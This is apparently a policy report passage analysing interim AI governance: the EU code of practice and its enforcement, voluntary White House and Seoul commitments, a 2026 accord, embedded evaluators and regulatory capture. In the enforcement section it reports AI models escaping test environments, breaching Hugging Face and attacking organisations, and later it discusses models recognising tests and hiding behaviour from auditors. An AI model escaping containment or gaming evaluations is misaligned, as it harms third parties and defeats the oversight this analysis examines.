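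A developer could fill every row of the table and still give the monitoring executive only two staff and no access to the models. Measure 8.2 is supposed to prevent this by requiring that those responsible have appropriate people, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. Neither measure sets numerical requirements. Budgets and computing quotas are at least easy to compare across companies, but culture is among the hardest things in the Code to inspect.

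On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8. It covers the whole commitment but concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the need for clarification greatest, even though that measure is one of the more concrete parts of the chapter. The study applies the methods that EU lawyers use to interpret legislation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, their place among the surrounding provisions and related law, and their purpose. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist.

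The word "assurance" can illustrate how the three steps turn a vague term into a requirement that someone can check (the example is not from the study). In ordinary English it might mean just a confident statement from a manager. But the measure lists monitoring separately, so assurance must mean something different from monitoring. Its purpose is to let the board rely on a view that doesn't come from the people responsible for the risk, and an auditor who reports to the head of research could hardly provide that.

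A company that wants to know whether its auditor is independent enough can now consult the Act, the Code, a study of the Code and a checklist in that study. Only the Act is legally binding. Each source is more specific than the one before it, so interim rules can approach the precision of a standard without a standards committee. Unlike a standard, though, the checklist appeared more than fifteen months after the Code and two months after the AI Office sent its first questions to providers.

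### What the Commission's guidelines settle

The Code tells companies how to comply, and the Commission's guidelines for providers address which companies have to. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, according to *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list kept by the Portuguese government. Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that they are not binding, but that they give the Commission's interpretation and will guide its enforcement. Only the EU's courts can overrule that interpretation, and a provider would probably have to face an adverse decision before it could ask them to.

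Under the guidelines, the rough test for whether a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself is whether it used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional. If the original took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a second company would need more than 10^24 FLOP of further training before it took on a provider's duties, and then only for its modification. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

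They also clarify what it means to place a model on the market, which brings a company under the Act. Selling access counts, and so does building the model into a product. According to the FAQ, using a model only internally can count too, if that use is essential for a product or service the company provides to others or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This delay matters less for frontier AI, where companies replace their best models within months.

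### Full signature, partial signature, refusal

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI have signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. As of January 2026, Meta was the most prominent company to have refused. When it refused, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

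| | Duties of all providers (Article 53) | Duties for systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the whole Code | Points to the Code | Points to the Code |
| xAI | Must show its own adequate means | Points to the Code |
| Meta | Must show its own adequate means | Must show its own adequate means |
| Follows a cited harmonised standard (none exists) | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity |

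Providers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the Code, including providers based outside the EU that place a model on the EU market. A company that refuses the Code avoids making specific promises, but it must work out for itself what "adequate" means and persuade the Commission that its measures qualify. The guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. They also warn that non-signatories may face more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. For signatories, the Commission says it will focus on whether they are keeping to the Code.

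xAI's choice is odd at first sight, since it accepted the long and expensive chapter and refused the two short ones. It objected in particular to the copyright provisions, which it called an over-reach. The Act's own copyright duty still applies to xAI, so it has avoided the Code's particular measures and nothing more.

The Code has some influence even over companies that never signed it. If the AI Office measures everyone's conduct against the Code, the easiest way for a company that hasn't signed to show adequate means of compliance is to do roughly what the Code describes. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The law requires compliance with its own articles, not with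 the Code's chapters, so treating the chapters as the requirement shows that the Code is already serving partly as a standard.

### What a breach could cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €2 billion:

3% × €2,000 million = €60 million

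The maximum is €60 million, because that is more than €15 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum stays at €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. For breaches of the Act's other rules, smaller companies face the lower of the two limits. Article 101 has no such exception, so smaller companies rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

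The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model for testing, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. Before deciding, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

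A breach of the Code alone is not on the list, since the Code isn't law. But the Commission must take a provider's commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. The article doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower it. A company that signed the Code and tried to follow it would expect a lower fine, and one that signed and ignored it might reasonably expect a higher one.

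Fines on this scale alone would not deter a company that spends billions on training. The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is a stronger threat. If the provider in the example earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, losing a year of EU sales would cost it €400 million, nearly seven times the maximum fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the duties applied, but the Commission could not enforce them. The AI Office said it would treat signatories who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and Mätzler, who dealt with it on behalf of clients, found its approach "very cooperative". The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a date the Digital Omnibus did not change.

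On 24 August the Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expects a provider to have already checked whether its model is general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk, written the documentation, and appointed a representative. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

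Signing the Code did not keep OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents contained. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had signed the whole Code, including the chapter that requires them to assess the risk of loss of control.

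Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. In mid-October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews.

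An authority found the disclosures inadequate and asked for more, which is the best evidence so far that the Code's legal backing makes a difference. A company that has made only a voluntary commitment can publish what it likes and stop there, but a provider that ignores such a request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine.

News reports have tended to overstate how far enforcement has gone. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) both described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing'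 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days later. At that point, the Commission had not announced any finding of a breach under these rules or any fine.

The code may not cover the incidents at all, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and the escapes happened during tests. Legal experts cited this exemption in October when they questioned whether the Act applied, but Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

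The text of the Act gives some support to each side. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and the word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which could arguably include an attack on somebody else's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape. Much depends on whether the models involved were already on the market, in the broad sense of the Commission's guidelines. If they were, the exemption doesn't apply. If they were not, the companies have a strong case, and the Code's commitments on risk during development would have little legal basis at the stage where frontier developers first encounter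 new dangers.

### Whose definitions does the AI Office enforce?

Martino Lena's main criticism is that the Office enforces rules whose key terms the companies define. Under the Code, providers must disclose and justify many things, but they largely decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so a provider could meet its commitments while revealing little.

Her examples come from frontier developers' recent conduct. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, the model sometimes refused dangerous requests. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have helped. That choice is defensible and errs on the side of overstating danger, but the model's safety documentation didn't identify it as a choice rather than a technical necessity. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released it anyway, relying mainly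 on the model's alignment, meaning its trained disposition to behave as intended. Better science would not have shown the company how much loss of monitoring was too much. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from pre-release testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, and a few days later promised to embed outside evaluators in the company.

Signatories do, however, have to justify the criteria by which they accept risk, as Martino Lena acknowledges, and the Office can run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The code also gives no presumption of conformity, so if a company sets a lax threshold and meets it, the Office can accept that the company followed its own framework and still find that it failed to mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires. Under a harmonised standard that left the threshold to the company, the Office would first have to overcome that presumption.

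Fixed thresholds might also be worse. Martino Lena herself thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. A number written into the Code in July 2025 would have been based on models that are now far behind the frontier.

These replies show that the Office has the authority to question a company's definitions, but not that it can do so well. To reject a risk threshold as too lax, its staff need a view of what a reasonable one would be, and the companies have more evidence about that than anyone else. In the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and Council added to the Act that the AI Office should receive adequate resources, which suggests that they also worried about its capacity. The criticism is therefore strongest for risk acceptance and the design of tests. It is much weaker for Measure 8.1 or the encryption measure, where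 an inspector can compare what a company does with requirements the company didn't write.

Martino Lena proposes that the next revision of the Code include a public list, owned by the AI Office, of the points in model development where developers make judgements of this kind. Each provider would have to state what it decided at each point and why. The Office wouldn't dictate the answers, but it could compare them and see which company was the outlier. This would not produce a standard, and companies might answer with boilerplate. But it would give the Office a record of what everyone in the field does, which standards committees usually start from and frontier AI still lacks.

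## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Unlike the EU code of practice, which is backed by a statute, most promises that frontier developers have made to governments are backed only by publicity, and the companies have kept them unevenly. The most careful evidence concerns the first major set, which the White House secured in 2023. By the end of 2024, the average signatory had published proof of keeping about half of what it promised.

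### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect model weights (a model's parameters), reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models can and can't do. The last two commitments, to research societal risks and to use AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, were among the vaguest.

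The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, which made them interim soft law. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments Biden's administration had asked for.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any the industry had already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it did not cover a signatory's next model if that model only equalled GPT-4. The September text instead compared new models with each company's own best model, which made more sense for companies behind the frontier.

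Neither version gave anyone the job of checking.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. They then checked whether the public documents of each of 16 companies showed that it had met each indicator, which gave 480 results.

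The researchers read blog posts, research papers, safety policies and similar material that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, and used an AI search engine to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports, so they judged each company only on what it had chosen to publish. Two of the researchers answered every question separately, giving a source and a quotation for each answer, and the whole team settled disagreements.

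A company's score is its number of yes answers divided by 30. OpenAI came top:

| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI's points | What OpenAI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | |
| Model weight security | 3 | 2 | Programme to detect insider threats |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 2 | |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 4 | |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
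| Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Total | 30 | 25 | |

25 ÷ 30 = 83.3%

Commitments with more indicators count for more in a company's overall score. Public reporting is worth seven points and model weight security is worth three, although a stolen model could do far more damage than an incomplete description of a model. The weighting hardly affects OpenAI's score, which would be 85% if all eight commitments counted equally.

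### From 83% to 13%

Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The other ten companies scored between 53% (IBM) and 13% (Apple). The published abstract gives the average as 52%, but the results section gives 53.3%. The difference seems to come from Adobe's score, which is listed as 36.7%, while the paper's group averages imply 50%.

Companies that signed in July 2023 did better, averaging 69.0% against 44.6% for those that signed in September. The September group still had 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies were already working in ways that fitted the commitments.

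They found a similar split by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. Its six members at the time had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for everyone else. This is nearly the same finding, because all six members signed in July. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, well below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but signing early doesn't seem to have helped by itself. Forum members build the most capable models, publish long technical reports about them and employ people to write safety policies, any of which could explain their lead.

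The companies did worst on weight security. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored two points each and Google and Amazon must have scored one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.) Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats.

The score for the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws was little better, at 34%, and eight companies scored zero. This is harder to excuse, because a company might have good reasons to hide how it guards its weights, but a bounty has to be public to attract reports.

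### A broken promise or an undisclosed one?

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept any of the other seven privately and still scored zero, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

OpenAI's five zeros differ in how clearly they show a broken commitment. Two are for public reporting on limitations and appropriate uses. OpenAI had promised to publish this information, so it broke that commitment, at least as the researchers read the text. The third is for an insider threat programme, which may have existed without being made public. The fourth is for "empowering" its trust and safety team, which is close to a matter of opinion, and only Google and Inflection got that point. None of the 16 companies got the fifth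 point, for helping citizens understand AI, so the loosely defined scoring criterion is probably partly to blame.

Secrecy only partly excuses the low scores on weight security. At least one company publicly met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose something without helping thieves. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect. The researchers blame the commitments for those zeros, because the White House asked much the same of every company.

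Errors in the other direction worry me less than they should worry a reader of the headline average, so they deserve a count. 

Eight companies earned all four watermarking points because they made no audio or image models, so the commitment did not apply to them. Those four points are worth 13 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score. A company that scored 11 out of 30 (37%) this way would have scored 7 out of 26 (27%) if the researchers had left those questions out.

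The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores relied on public documents such as blog posts, which rarely reveal neglect. OpenAI, for example, had full marks for red-teaming at the end of 2024. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported in September 2026, from company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

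Vague wording made the scoring itself shaky. The two researchers agreed at first on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. On yes-or-no questions where about half the answers are yes, two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Measured from that baseline, their agreement was only moderate:

(0.76 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.5

They disagreed on 117 answers, about seven per company, and each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI and Anthropic are only one answer apart, which is not a meaningful difference. The gap between the Forum's members and the other companies is about ten answers, too large to be explained by judgement calls.

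The study is good evidence of which companies document their conduct, but much weaker evidence of how they behave. It also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies do. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment, so that outsiders can tell new behaviour from old. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its actions to its promises. Other companies' accounts of their own conduct were less reliable. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered AI systems.

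### Seoul asked for a document by a date

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were narrower. Nine of the companies had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China and Elon Musk's xAI.

Their central promise was to each publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This is a policy stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Signatories were to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. If they couldn't, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

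METR, the nonprofit evaluator, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten were original Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other six original signatories were not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.

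Ten of 16 companies published frameworks, a better result than the White House commitments got. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit prompted at most seven. Most of those seven appeared within days of the deadline, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months but took six.

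The companies also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, and whether they kept that promise proved easier to dispute. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay a breach of the Seoul commitments. Google said the March version was experimental. The commitments don't define a release, and there was nobody to settle the dispute.

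### Companies can rewrite their own frameworks

Companies can change the frameworks they write for themselves. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A month later, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy to exclude theft by some insiders who already had access to the systems that handle model weights. Days later, the company announced that the standard now applied. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for weakening a requirement just before having to meet it.

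The same episode contains some of the best evidence that a framework can constrain a company. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the dangerous threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards because its policy required them when it could not rule that out. The safeguards cost money and blocked some legitimate users, and no law required them.

The larger change came in February 2026. Earlier versions of the policy had committed Anthropic to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. The third version dropped that commitment. *Time* reported that the company would now consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

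Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not acted as it had hoped when it wrote the first version in 2023. A single company probably could not provide some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for more dangerous models, especially those against theft by states. Anthropic also argued that if the most careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. In exchange, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every few months, with outside review in some cases.

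Critics saw this as a company abandoning its most important promise when keeping it was close to requiring a sacrifice. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, was more sympathetic but told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment that would cause alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise anyway. The old policy was valuable because it was unconditional. A company that pledges to stop if it is in the lead decides for itself whether it is, and if its rivals make the same pledge, they can all continue development. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the thresholds, though Seoul let each company choose its own thresholds and presumably change them. However, the new policy's risk reports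 give outsiders claims to dispute more often than the old policy did.

### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. It runs to two pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
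- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

This is close to the arrangement the EU code suggests in Measure 8.1, with its separate roles for owning, monitoring and auditing risk.

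The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though the government's later statements list SpaceX instead of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not this time. Before the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

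The accord has no penalty for companies that break it. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". The signatories acknowledged that governments might one day turn the measures into law. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October the administration's AI task force told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force attached no sanction to the warning.

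The accord originally had no dates. The task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
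| Settle its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These deadlines are not legally binding, though some coverage says they are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, writes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

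### Hiring an auditor before there is anything to audit against

An audit compares what a company does with a set of criteria, such as accounting rules for a firm's books or FIPS 140-3 for an encryption module. Under the December timetable, the companies hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, and they write those standards themselves.

Two developers might both promise that their models will not access technical systems in unintended ways. One developer's auditor might confirm that the company keeps logs of its agents' actions and that somebody reads them. The other's might spend weeks giving agents difficult tasks in a sealed environment and watching whether they try to get out. Both auditors could report that the controls work, and both developers would have kept the commitment. A customer or an official who compared the two reports would learn very little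 about which developer was safer.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who is qualified to audit, what independence requires and how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the objection is still sound. Auditors also need enough access to reach a conclusion and the freedom to publish it even if the client dislikes it.

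An auditor who arrives in December has a few options, none very satisfactory. It could wait for the company to write its minimum standards and then test the company against them. That would show whether the company follows its own rules, but the rules could be lax. It could help write the standards while there is nothing to audit, but it would then be reviewing its own work, which Desai gives as a reason to doubt an auditor's objectivity. Or it could use the safety and security chapter of the EU code, which at least four of the accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) have already signed. The chapter's measures are more detailed than the accord's, but they let each company choose its own thresholds for acceptable risk.

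There may be no good criteria for the hardest part of an auditor's job, certifying that models do not misbehave. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that forced disclosure works when a company is merely keeping a secret, but becomes less effective when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. Even an auditor with full access to such a model could reach false conclusions about it. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on one person's ratings of six cases.

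There is still a decent argument for hiring auditors early. Negotiating access to a frontier developer takes time, and auditors will quickly find out which standards are missing once they start work. The European experience suggests that companies waiting for a formal standard would wait until about 2030. The timetable would be much stronger with a deadline for finishing the audits. As Stan points out, no such deadline exists, and nothing establishes whether the auditors must publish.

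### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

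OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic (METR) | OpenAI (four assessors) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
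| Company veto over reports | No | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delay | None announced | OpenAI may request one |

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, an early test of the power to redact. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but a company hiding embarrassing evidence would give the same reason. Readers have to trust METR that the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

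METR was at least willing to contradict its host. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected of future models. The timing doesn't prove that METR caused the disclosure. Still, an outsider relying only on Anthropic's published documents, as the White House study did, could not have corrected the risk report.

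METR's staff have less power over Anthropic than bank examiners have over a bank. They are at Anthropic by invitation, and they can't stop a release. A bank can't send its examiners home, and the examiners' agency can punish it.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest promises are also the vaguest. In early December 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that hosts conferences on UK–US relations. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The signatories promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control, and respect human dignity and the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They have no deadlines or auditors,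 and a company could probably defend almost any conduct as honest by design, so it would be difficult to write questions like Wang and colleagues' 30 for them.

### Which promises companies keep

Companies do not always keep specific commitments better than vague ones. A bug bounty that covers AI systems is one of the most concrete commitments, and anyone can check for it, yet half the companies scored no points for it. Joining a forum for sharing information about risks is much vaguer, and all 16 companies got that point because each had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Membership took little effort and made them look good. Sharing non-public information with the government was more demanding, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to do it.

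Companies mostly keep promises that fit their business, such as describing what a model can do, and promises they can keep with one public act by a set date, such as publishing a framework before a summit. They neglect work that costs money every month and that outsiders can't see, such as watching for insider threats. The promises most at risk are those that would slow a company down while its rivals carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened promises of this kind, citing competitors.

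If that pattern holds, the six signatories of the accord will probably meet most of the December and January deadlines. Forming a team, hiring an auditor and announcing a roadmap are visible steps with set dates, and they are cheap for companies of this size. The companies are less certain to meet the accord's demand that they fix what the auditors find, because it has no deadline and might one day require them to hold back a model that is ready to sell.

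## Can industry capture interim rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to benefit itself at the public's expense. Interim rules look vulnerable to capture because governments write them in a hurry, on subjects the companies know best, and often need the companies to agree to them. So far, there is much better evidence of influence than of capture. Developers won concessions in the EU's code of practice, most clearly on copyright, but failed to get rid of outside testing. Outsiders can hardly tell whether companies have influenced or captured the committee that writes the EU's formal AI standards, because its working papers are confidential.

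### From truck weights to a burden of proof

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries generally acquire their regulation, and that regulators design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A state can keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices, and firms offer votes and money in return. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which railways wanted low and farmers who owned trucks wanted high. He found that limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

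In this version of capture, the rules are too strict. The AI equivalent would be a large developer lobbying for a licence that only large developers can afford. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a much looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, almost all successful lobbying is capture, so the term no longer implies wrongdoing.

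In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test. Regulation must shift consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry's own intent and action must cause the shift. In the same book, Carpenter puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges capture. They should state what the public interest required, in terms that others could refute, and show that policy moved away from it. They should also show that the industry wanted the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

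Suppose a draft code requires outside testing before a model's release and the final version doesn't. A company's letter asking for the deletion would prove that it wanted the change, and records of its meetings with the drafters might show how it influenced them. But anyone alleging capture would still have to argue that the requirement was worth keeping. The drafters may have dropped it after learning that there were too few qualified testers, in which case the company got what it asked for but the public lost little.

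Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule, from weak capture, where the rule does some good but less than it should. Weak capture is the more likely problem for interim rules on frontier AI, because the alternative to a diluted code is often several years with no rules.

### When does relying on expertise become capture?

In their 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. A bad rule that no company asked for isn't capture, and neither is lobbying that fails or makes a rule better. They consider some industry participation inevitable and even desirable, because regulators need to see what companies are doing and need technical help to understand it.

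Officials can ask a developer how long a test takes, how much it costs or how often it gives a false alarm. These are questions of fact, and a university laboratory or a competitor could check the answers. How much risk is acceptable is a matter of judgment, and a developer has no special claim to decide it. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a company that says a test is "infeasible" may mean that nobody knows how to run it, or that running it would delay a release by a month.

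*Law Proofing the Future* argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. It lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely. Frontier AI has all three, so capture is a reasonable concern, but these conditions don't show that it has happened.

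### Where companies can push while there is no standard

Officials can compare a company's claims with a published standard. Without one, they have to rely more on the companies for information. Developers know how their models behave under test and which safeguards users have broken, and they can steer a regulator without lying, by volunteering the tests they already pass.

Staffing matters for a similar reason. It takes months to read drafts, attend meetings and propose wording, and a large company can pay several people to do it. A charity might have one person who also covers toys and medical devices. Whoever drafts the text that others comment on has a considerable advantage, even in a committee where all members have equal rights.

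Agenda-setting happens earlier and determines which problems the rules address. If officials spend a year discussing how future models might help to make biological weapons, they may have little time left to address discrimination by models already on sale. Outsiders who later compare drafts won't see this influence, because no clause on discrimination was written and then deleted.

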